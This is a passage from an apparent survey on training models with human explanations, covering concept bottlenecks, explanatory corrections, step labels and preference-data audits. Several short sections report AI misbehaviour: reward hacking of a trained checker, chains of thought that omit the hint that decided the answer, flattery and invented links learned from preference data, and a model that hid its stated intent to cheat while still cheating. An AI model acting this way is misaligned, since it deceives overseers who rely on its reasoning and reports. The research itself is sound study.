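Each action in the full version improved the classifier about twice as much as one in the comparison version, so people needed fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy. However, the comparison group labelled almost four times as many messages, and a classifier that used every word in those messages was the most accurate. Explaining corrections is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. The word tools may also have discouraged labelling, since three people with the full version labelled no messages.

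To test their understanding, participants read three short messages on new topics, swimming and tennis, which were supposedly the only messages the software had learned from. They then predicted where it would file 12 other messages and explained why. Kulesza and colleagues had written each message so that only one thing decided the answer: an obvious word, a word with no natural link to the topic, or the sizes of the folders. The groups scored about the same on the obvious words, which people can spot if they know the topic. On the unrelated words, which require knowledge of the model, the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the comparison group 2.8. Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size, although the full version displayed it with every output.

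This is direct evidence that one procedure can improve both a model and its user's understanding of it, which none of the studies of training on marks measured. However, the researchers graded only the reasons people gave and ignored the folders they guessed, because some might have guessed at random. The experiment therefore does not show how accurately anyone predicted the classifier. During the test, only the full-version group had a list of important words like the one in EluciDebug, so some of the difference between the groups may come from reading that list. The full version added explanations and word corrections together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing the model's reasons from the effect of changing them.

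### Turning one correction into several examples

A user can directly change the number that naive Bayes has for each word, but a neural network has no such number to change. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed CAIPI, an algorithm that instead converts corrections into ordinary training examples. It works with any classifier and any method that explains single outputs, and their version used LIME. The work appeared at a conference the following year as *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*.

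In each round, CAIPI picks an unlabelled example that would be informative, such as one near the boundary between two classes, and shows the model's output with its explanation. What the person does next depends on what she sees:

- If the output and the explanation are both right, she does nothing.
- If the output is wrong, she gives the correct label and leaves the explanation alone.
- If the output is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the words or pixels that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

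For each marked item, CAIPI makes several copies of the example with the same label and changes only that item. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative, or one that occurs in another training example of the same class. If a user marks three words and CAIPI makes five copies for each, that correction produces 15 counterexamples. CAIPI adds them to the training set and retrains the model.

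In the two-feature example, a person who marks feature 2 on the input (1, 1) produces the counterexample (1, −1), which keeps its positive label. The model with weights (4, 0) gives that label a probability of 0.98, for a label loss of 0.02, while the model with weights (2, 2) gives it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Ordinary training on labels therefore now favours the model that ignores feature 2, without a penalty on gradients.

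Counterexamples also penalize the tanh model, which relied entirely on feature 2 but had almost no gradient with respect to it. The model gives the counterexample's label a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 4.02. Unlike a gradient, a counterexample changes the feature by as much as it might actually vary.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner, like the grey squares in the digit experiment of Ross and colleagues. Without counterexamples, a small network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one counterexample per training image raised its accuracy to 82%, and adding several raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty.

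The kind of model also mattered. On the small coloured images with two valid rules, a linear classifier that favours a few large weights moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported. One that spreads its weight over many features barely changed, because it could fit the counterexamples while still using a mixture of both rules.

In all these experiments, a program supplied the corrections, and it found every item that the explanation had wrongly shown as relevant. The clothing experiment did not use the loop, since every training image received its counterexamples in advance. The results show how perfect corrections can change a model, but not how many of those corrections real users would make.

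In a separate questionnaire, Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions in which a machine supposedly learned a rule about tiny black-and-white images. The machine's outputs were the same in every session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, and only the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the machine had learned the correct rule. That rose to 65% when the explanations ended up matching the correct rule and fell to 12% when they did not. The students did not correct the machine or predict its outputs, so the questionnaire measured only how explanations affect belief. The effect would presumably have been as large if the explanations had been false.

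### Plant scientists in the loop

Experts can often tell that evidence is irrelevant even when they could not have guessed that a model would use it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) involved plant scientists in training a neural network to detect disease from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point.

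The network was highly accurate. According to *Trust in AI but not blindly*, a news report on the study, the network's explanations showed that it focused on areas that plant experts said could not be relevant to the disease. After the experts corrected the network, its detection rate fell only slightly, and it based its conclusions on evidence they accepted.

A successful correction should slightly lower the detection rate on test images from the same source as the training images, because the irrelevant areas still give a useful clue in those images. According to the news report, predictions should become more reliable in the long run. This is plausible, but a detection rate on similar images cannot confirm it.

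### Removing a concept while a language model trains

Marks on words or pixels are a poor way to correct a language model that has started to flatter its users, because flattery is a property of a whole response and no particular word in the prompt causes it. Researchers instead look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A concept often corresponds to a direction among these numbers, and the further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the text expresses the concept.

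Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such directions to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. The researchers identify an unwanted concept inside the model and ablate it, or remove its representation, during that training. If $h$ is a list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the usual way to remove the direction is

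$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

In the two-feature example, ablating feature 2 leaves the model with $z = w_1x_1$, so training can fit the labels only by changing $w_1$, and $w_2$ keeps its starting value. If that value was near zero, the finished model will not rely on feature 2 on new inputs, even once the developer stops ablating it, but if it was large, the model still will. Ablation can prevent a model from learning to use a concept, but it does not remove reliance the model already had.

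The labels and the training examples stay the same, which is useful when a developer cannot collect data that separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) that research on this and similar methods has mostly used small, narrow datasets in which the researchers planted a misleading correlation. Ordinary training data contain many correlations, and nobody has a list of them.

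### Auditing preference data before training

Bhalla and colleagues tried to produce such a list for Dolci, a public dataset for training language models. One part of Dolci contains example responses for the model to imitate, and another contains prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to train the model to give responses more like the chosen ones. The model may also pick up other features that the chosen responses share, such as heavy formatting.

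To find out what that might be, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to concepts that people recognise. The researchers grouped related features and sorted the response pairs into clusters by topic. For feature group $m$ and cluster $B_k$, they then calculated

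$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\notin B_k} u_{i,m},$$

where $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more often the features in the group appear in the chosen response of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset, for example if chosen responses are longer everywhere. A language model describes each cluster in words, and a person browses the examples to see whether the description is right.

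The features that the data favoured became more common in the model's responses after DPO, and the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. When the researchers started from particular kinds of prompt instead, the figure was 58%, partly because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. A developer who inspects the data can therefore predict much of how training will shift a model's behaviour on average. The researchers did not test whether a developer could also predict the model's response to a given prompt.

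The audit found a number of pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. In other clusters, the preference was for flattering answers to speculative physics questions, or for many web links in responses on sensitive topics. Almost all of these links were invented.

The methods for correcting these faults follow from a standard result about training on rewards. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the ideal trained model has

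$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to the original. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, so that an unwanted concept has a term of its own. Reward shaping subtracts a score for that concept, $s_u$, to give $r' = r - \lambda s_u$.

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at first, but one contains flattery, which adds 1 to its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, training makes the flattering response $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the plain one. Subtracting 1 for flattery makes the two equally likely again, and subtracting 2 makes the plain response about 7.4 times as likely as the flattering one. By choosing $\lambda$, the developer can cancel or reverse the data's reward for flattery.

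Bhalla and colleagues compared reward shaping with three other methods:

- Data filtering removes the examples or words in which the unwanted concept explains why one response was preferred.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and omits it afterwards. The instruction accounts for the trait, so the model has less need to adopt it generally.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted concept during training. The model then already expresses the concept, and training has less reason to strengthen it.

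The table shows how the trained models behaved on test prompts.

| Behaviour | Result of the corrections |
|---|---|
| Traits planted in 5% of the training prompts, such as formality or talk of goblins | All four methods reduced them substantially, but removing single words worked less well for broad traits |
| Bold text, tables, emojis, dashes and ruled lines | Word filtering and reward shaping did best, but targeting one kind of formatting also reduced the others |
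| Complying with harmful requests | Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without more refusals of harmless ones, across four models |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | A statistically significant reduction |
| Flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising test questions | Reductions on average, none statistically significant |

Many of the weaker results arise because the calculation assumes that concepts are independent, while formatting habits tend to occur together. For instance, a detector trained to find bold text responded to decorated text in general. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but removed less of the formatting they targeted. These side effects make the model harder to predict. A user who heard only that the developer had trained it to use less bold text would not expect tables to become rarer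 as well.

Filtering the relevant examples out of the preference data did not stop DPO from strengthening the fan fiction behaviour. The researchers then found a much larger cluster of such examples in data from an earlier stage of training, so inspecting the preference data had shown them only part of what the model had learned from.

### Faulty explanations and worn-out tools

A person can correct only the faults that an explanation reveals. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) notes that CAIPI applies an explainer to a finished model, which can give fragile and unfaithful explanations, and credits this point to Stefano Teso, one of CAIPI's inventors. LIME depends on random samples, so it sometimes gives different explanations for the same output. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the items that came up most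 often, which makes the explanation more stable, but it can still be wrong.

An explanation does more harm when it omits a feature the model uses than when it includes one the model doesn't use. Suppose LIME lists an unused word as influencing the email sorter, and the clerk marks it as irrelevant. The resulting counterexamples still have correct labels, so they do little damage beyond wasting some computing time. But if LIME omits the web-form footer, which the sorter does use, the clerk sees a correct output with a sensible explanation and approves it, so the fault stays in the model and she trusts it more.

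EluciDebug avoids this problem because its explanation shows the actual calculation. A developer can do the same wherever a simple model is good enough, but a simple model can't do most of what people want from a language model. CAIPI avoids the problem only partly. Its counterexamples constrain the model's outputs, so a model cannot satisfy them by changing only its explanations, which is what happened when Ferreira and colleagues supervised top-layer attention. But the choice of what to correct still depends on LIME.

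Inspecting activations has a similar weakness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. A feature for flattery may be active because the model is about to flatter someone, or because the user's message contains flattery.

Training against an inspection tool can also make the tool less useful. Before DPO, Bhalla and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations along which stronger steering produced more refusals. They tried to strengthen refusals by steering along this direction on the chosen responses during training. Afterwards, the same steering had less effect. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only some of the effect. Their explanation is that the data still favoured complying with harmful requests, so the model learned to compensate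 for the steering.

To fix this, they steered the model towards refusal on the rejected responses, some of which were refusals. The steering then accounted for the refusals in those responses, so training put less pressure on the model to refuse less often. This preserved more of the direction's effect and gave better results. Filtering and reward shaping also did less damage to the direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that reward shaping works well because it lets training reach the goal by any route, whereas steering forces the change through a particular layer.

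Developers can also check a correction with a measure not used in training. Bhalla and colleagues counted bold text and tables with a simple text search, which stays accurate no matter how much the model's activations change. Ferreira and colleagues kept some attribution methods out of training for the same reason.

Even a tool that stays accurate may not be worth using. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge such tools by whether they lead to better decisions than ordinary methods do. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internals. By that standard, the strongest part of *Anatomy of Post-Training* is the audit, which found unsafe examples that a developer could then remove or counteract in several ways. The corrections had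 more mixed results.

A forward simulation test, in which people predict the model's outputs, could expose a misleading explanation after several rounds of correction without any access to the model's internals. Kulesza and colleagues asked their participants for such predictions, and grading them would have taken almost no effort.

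## Concepts, written reasons and reasoning steps as training targets

LIME is a separate program that estimates how the email sorter works, so it can miss the web-form footer. A developer can avoid the estimate by building a sorter that produces readable intermediate output before its answer. This output can be a list of scores for named concepts, a sentence that gives a reason, or a series of reasoning steps. People supply the correct intermediate output for the training examples, and training penalises the model for departing from it. The output helps someone predict the model only if the answer depends on it in the way a reader would expect.

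### Concepts between the input and the answer

A concept is a property that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, which a model uses as an intermediate variable. A concept bottleneck model scores a fixed list of concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The idea is an old one, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for applying it to an ordinary neural network. One layer gets as many units as there are concepts, and each unit learns to match one of them. The model then has two stages,

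$$\hat c = s(x), \qquad \hat y = q(\hat c),$$

where $s$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores $\hat c$, and $q$ turns the scores into the answer $\hat y$.

Suppose an email sorter scores two concepts from 0 to 1, "reports a fault" and "asks for a refund". It computes $z = 4 \times \text{fault} + 2 \times \text{refund} - 3$ and files the email as a complaint if $z$ is above zero. An email about a leaking kettle gets 0.2 for fault and 0.9 for refund, so $z = -0.4$ and the sorter misses the complaint. A clerk who sees the 0.2 knows the fault score is too low. If she changes it to 1, $z$ rises to 2.8 and the sorter files the email as a complaint.

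Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $s$ learns to score concepts and $q$ learns to answer from the correct concepts, so neither stage sees the other until both are finished. In sequential training, $s$ learns first and $q$ then learns from its scores, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(q(s(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(s_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

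$L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, $L_C$ is the loss on a concept score, and $c_{ij}$ is the correct value of concept $j$ for example $i$. With $\lambda$ near zero, the model is an ordinary network, and training puts almost no constraint on what the layer represents. With a very large $\lambda$, the result approaches sequential training.

They tested all three on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The X-ray data had 36,369 records, in which radiologists had rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The model predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird data had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes such as beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had.

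| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, a typical distance from the correct value. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so its last two figures come from a probe, a simple classifier trained afterwards to find the concepts in the network's activations. The bottleneck did not increase error on knees, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The probe was much less accurate on the concepts than the bottleneck models were, so training a model on the concepts works better than looking for them later.

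Someone who knows birds could try to predict the joint model by judging the attributes herself. Even if she made no mistakes, the model's 3.1% error rate over 112 attributes means that they would disagree on three or four attributes in an average photograph. She would also have to work out what $q$ does with the scores, and for birds it adds up 112 weighted numbers for each of 200 species. Koh and colleagues measured what happens when someone corrects the concepts, but did not ask anybody to make such predictions.

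### Correcting concepts while the model is in use

Replacing the scores of two knee concepts with the correct values reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird experiment, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. In both experiments, a program looked up the correct values in the dataset. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic because the experiment assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

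Changing a score also tests a counterfactual about the model, such as whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a narrowed joint space. Making the same change in the patient may not have the same effect. For example, a model can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score would then improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

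The model that works best when an observer corrects its concepts isn't always the best one without corrections. Independent training gave the most accurate knee grades when all ten concepts were corrected, but was slightly worse than the best alternative when none were, because $q$ had learned only from correct concepts. Corrections also helped less when $q$ was a linear formula than when it was a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The neural network's advantage is a problem for predictability, because the property-price experiment suggests that even a linear formula with eight features is too hard for people to simulate.

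Giving one knee model the correct concept values slightly increased its error. This was a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which puts very little weight on the concepts, and its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were supposed to represent.

### Leakage

A concept score can take many values, but a reader learns little more from it than whether the concept is present. The exact value can also carry information about something other than the concept. Researchers call this leakage, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three papers, from 2021 to 2025, that showed it in concept bottleneck models.

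The invented sorter shows how it arises. Two emails both report a fault, and neither asks for a refund. The first is a complaint sent through the web form. The second has no footer and is not a complaint, because the customer is only thanking the company for a repair. Joint training can separate them by letting the footer raise the fault score:

| Email | "Reports a fault" | "Asks for a refund" | $z$ | Output |
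|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, with footer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Complaint |
| Thanks for a repair, no footer | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.6 | Other |

If the second email also had a fault score of 0.95, the sorter would misclassify it as a complaint. Lowering the score to 0.55 reduces the label loss on that email by 0.88 and increases the concept loss by 0.55, so the change lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 1.6. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in their main joint model for knees and to 0.01 in the one for birds.

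Checking concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, because 0.95 and 0.55 both count as a correct "yes". The joint bird model had the lowest concept error of the three and was also the most accurate bottleneck model on species. Some of that advantage could come from leakage, since joint training lets a model adjust its version of the concepts to suit the answer.

Leakage prevents the observer from using the concepts to predict the model's output, as she was supposed to be able to do. She reads the two emails, notes that both report a fault and neither asks for a refund, and wrongly expects the same output for both. If the software displays its scores, she can work out the output with the formula, but only after the model has run. She still cannot tell from a new email whether the fault score will be 0.95 or 0.55. If she corrects both fault scores to 1, she removes the hidden information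 and the sorter gets the second email wrong.

Independent training is the most direct remedy. Since $q$ sees only correct concepts during training, it never learns to use any other information in the scores. In sequential training, training doesn't reward $s$ for adding information about the answer, but $q$ can still learn to use any pattern that happens to be in the scores. As the bird results suggest, independent training lowers accuracy when the listed concepts leave out information needed for the answer.

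### A language model built on a fixed library of concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but a language model needs many more because it writes about so many subjects. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in blocks instead of always writing the next word.

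No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one and fixed it before training. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A language model wrote a name and description for each concept. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all describe content, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and AI alignment. A smaller network then labeled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts.

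People therefore supplied very little of the supervision directly; they checked a sample of the names. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. In 55% of their ratings they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they did not. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The names are therefore readable, but the study did not test whether knowing them helps anyone predict what Steerling will write.

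The concept module sits just before the layer that chooses words. It takes the network's activations $h$ at each position and splits them into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Each $k_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a concept in the library, and $K_i$ is a direction the model learns for that concept. The unknown concepts have the same form, but they emerge during training instead of coming from the library, and there are three times as many of them as known concepts. The residual is the rest of $h$. The logit (score) of a possible output word $y$ is the product of $h$ with a list of weights $W_y$, so it splits into the same parts. Known concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i K_i^\top W_y$.

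Training uses four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting words. The second, the concept loss, compares the scores with the labels. The labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the program first combines the scores at the masked positions into a probability that the concept occurs at least once. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones miss, and an independence loss discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

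This arithmetic gives each concept's exact contribution, even under leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a score labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The formula would still correctly predict how the output changes when someone edits the score, but the label would describe only part of what the score means. To limit leakage, training at first replaced the model's known-concept scores with the correct ones, much as independent training does. These replacements became rarer and stopped by the end of the second training phase, because nobody supplies correct concepts when the model is in use.

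Their published measures do not rule out hidden information, because they don't show how much information a known concept's score carries beyond its label. After the final training phase, the concept module accounted for 89% of the size of the contributions to the logits, but this figure combines known and unknown concepts. The independence loss, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 in that phase, so the two groups overlapped more.

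Even without leakage, a person would struggle to use the account to predict the next word. Steerling computes each logit from up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, far more terms than people can add up in their heads. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) has a similar problem. It describes a language model that classifies a text by its resemblance to learned prototypes, and illustrates each prototype with a training example. A reader can see how much every prototype contributes, but accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000 of them.

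#### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module at several levels of compute to test whether the performance penalty grows with scale. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million, and about 4% in Steerling. It would take up less than 1% in the largest current models if the library stayed the same size. The researchers fitted curves to the lowest loss achievable at each level of compute. For models that write one word after another, each doubling of compute reduced the loss by about 4.1% without the module and 4.7% with it. For diffusion models the figures were 3.6% and 4.9%.

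Madsen and colleagues point out that the library is far too large for the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper. Those figures therefore do not mean that concepts make a model learn faster. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. The full-size model, Steerling, had a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models' curves.

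Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six tests, while five other models averaged between 27.9% and 55.4%. These comparisons cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and design.

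Correcting Steerling through its concepts worked less well than correcting a knee grade. To make the model write about a concept, the researchers added the concept's direction to its activations. After the first training phase, this expressed the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Extra training on such edits raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

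Madsen and colleagues list further limits. The library is fixed and mostly describes topics, they tried only one bottleneck design, the labels apply to whole passages, and training ended with imitation of example responses. They also say that their guarantees cover particular questions about an output and do not make the whole network understandable. The focus on topics matters a good deal for prediction, because someone who knows that a concept such as "state elections" raised the probability of a word can tell what the model is writing about, but not which candidate it will say won.

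### Reasons learned alongside the label

A list of concepts is a clumsy way to explain many decisions, and a person often finds it easier to give the reason. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, proposed a method called TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), in which every training example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and an explanation $e$ from someone who knows the field. The model learns to predict the last two together:

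$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid y, x).$$

The simplest version treats each pair of label and explanation as a single new label. The email sorter would choose among labels such as "complaint, because the goods were faulty" and "complaint, because the parcel was late". Any ordinary classifier could learn these combined labels without modification. A second version has one network with separate outputs for the label and the explanation. In a third version, the network learns to place inputs close together when their labels and explanations are similar. For a new input, it finds the nearest training examples and averages their labels and explanations.

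Codella and colleagues tried these ideas on a made-up noughts-and-crosses dataset and three real ones, covering the beauty of photographs, the pleasantness of smells and the diagnosis of skin lesions. None of the real datasets came with explanations collected for the purpose, so they used available data instead, such as 11 ratings of attributes related to beauty for the photographs and 47 groups of similar-looking images, made by a non-expert, for the skin lesions. They report that models could learn such explanations reliably and that label accuracy sometimes improved.

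TED can score an explanation much as it scores a label, by comparing it with the one a person gave. This measures how well the model reproduces human reasons, which, like highlights, describe the task rather than the model. Codella and colleagues acknowledge that TED is meant to replicate a human expert's reasoning, not to examine the model's.

In the version with two outputs, suppose the email sorter learns to write "the customer reports broken goods" from the body of the email and learns the label from the web-form footer. Both outputs are correct throughout training, so neither loss trains the model to connect them. When the second company's mail arrives without footers, the sorter still writes that the customer reports broken goods but files the email as "other". A clerk who trusted the reason would have predicted "complaint". Koh and colleagues similarly point out that when a network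 predicts concepts alongside the answer, editing the concepts leaves the answer unchanged.

Merging the label and the reason into one output prevents the contradiction, but the stated reason may still not be why the model chose the label. For example, the footer can still lead the sorter to choose "complaint, because the goods were faulty".

#### Putting the reason first

In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues trained networks to write explanations either before or after a label was chosen. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for which they had collected written explanations. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The network that chose the label first was 84.0% accurate, about the same as a network trained on labels alone, but only about 35% of its explanations were correct in a sample of 100 pairs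 that it had labelled correctly. In another design, a network wrote the explanation first and a separate classifier chose the label from the explanation alone. This design was 81.7% accurate, and about 64% of its explanations were correct.

The second design uses the written explanation as a bottleneck. The label depends entirely on the explanation, so an incorrect explanation is more likely to lead to an incorrect label. However, a single phrase could reveal the label even if the rest of the explanation were nonsense. A classifier given only the human explanations recovered the label for about 97% of pairs, and some of that success may come from wording such as "cannot be both", which people tend to use when explaining contradictions.

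These networks were small by current standards. A modern language model usually writes its chain of thought before the answer, which resembles Camburu's second design, but it still has access to the question when it writes the answer. Koh and colleagues call this a side channel from the input to the output. The model can use the chain of thought, the question, or both, and training on correct answers does not determine which. Madsen and colleagues object to chains of thought for the same reason, that ordinary training does not tie the text a model writes to the computation behind its answer.

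The side channel matters in practice. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result shows that a fluent chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. Someone who relied on it to predict the model's answer to the same question without the hint would often be wrong.

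### Labels on reasoning steps

A chain of thought gives people more to correct than a single sentence does. A step label records whether one step in the chain is correct. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on step labels with training on final answers, using school arithmetic word problems. People read the model's solutions and marked the first mistake.

Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed fewer labels. But a model can reach the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, and feedback on the answer rewards this as much as a sound solution. In their experiments, good reasoning required either step labels or a learned checker that imitated them. Their best system reduced the share of wrong answers from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%. Among solutions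 with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did a much larger study in 2023 using harder competition problems. People gave about 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a checker, a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. For example, a solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 scores 0.89. If the third probability drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.28, and the low probability shows which step is likely wrong.

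A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a checker trained on step labels scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when the checker was trained only on final answers and 69.6% when the most common answer was chosen. The two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that controlled for this.

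The step labels changed which solution a user would see without changing the model that wrote the solutions. An observer might find the selected solutions easier to follow, but she would have to predict both that model and the checker, which is another neural network with its own process.

#### Automated labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive, so researchers soon automated most of the work. One method, used in Math-Shepherd (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, late 2023), has a model finish the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. This score measures how often a step leads to the correct answer, whereas human labellers judge whether the step itself is valid. The score also depends on how often the model recovers from mistakes and how hard the rest of the problem is, so it can be high for a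 false step or low for a valid one.

In January 2025, Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba reported that checkers trained on such scores were worse at finding mistakes than those trained on judgements by people or a strong language model. Results improved when they kept only the examples on which the completion method and a language-model judge agreed. For testing, the same team still relied on human experts, who marked the earliest mistake in the 3,400 solutions in its benchmark, ProcessBench.

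DeepSeek took a different approach that month with its reasoning model R1, training it mainly on rewards for correct final answers. Its researchers had tried rewarding individual steps but gave it up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the trained checker. With final-answer rewards, the chain of thought can take whatever form leads to correct answers, and humans have much less direct influence on the reasoning.

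Judging the text of a chain of thought also carries a risk similar to the one found with supervised attention. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, strong enough training made it stop stating the intention but keep cheating. The steps looked better, but an observer who relied on them would have predicted the model's behaviour less well.

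### Whether better steps help people foresee answers

Uesato and Lightman and their colleagues measured whether models' answers were correct, and Uesato's team also measured whether the reasoning was correct. Neither team asked people to predict what a model would answer, so their results can't distinguish predictability from accuracy.

A complete chain of thought usually contains the answer, so a prediction test would have to either cut the chain off halfway or show people the solution to one problem and ask them to predict the model's answer to a similar one. The second version is closer to what users need, because they want to know what the model will do before it has written anything.

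A model's answers can be predictable even when its reasoning steps are wrong. Suppose a shop subtracts coupons from the price before adding 10% tax, but a model always adds the tax first. For an $80 shirt with a $20 coupon, the model writes $88 − $20 = $68, when the correct price is $66. Someone who reads these steps can predict that the model will charge $45 for a $50 book with a $10 coupon, when the correct price is $44.

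Step labels would remove this mistake. People could foresee the remaining errors only if the steps revealed a pattern in them. Two retrained models could be equally accurate but differ in how predictable their errors are, and the only way to detect this difference would be to have people guess the models' answers.

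## Choosing and training models by how well people can anticipate them

When people supply highlights, concepts or step labels, they describe the task, and any gain in predictability is a by-product. A developer can instead make predictability the objective. The most direct way is to compare several accurate models and keep the one people anticipate best. The obstacle is that people must make a separate round of guesses for every candidate.

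### Searching for the model people can simulate fastest

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, designed a search that needs only a few rounds. They wrote the goal as a problem in Bayesian statistics. For data $X$ and a candidate model $M$,

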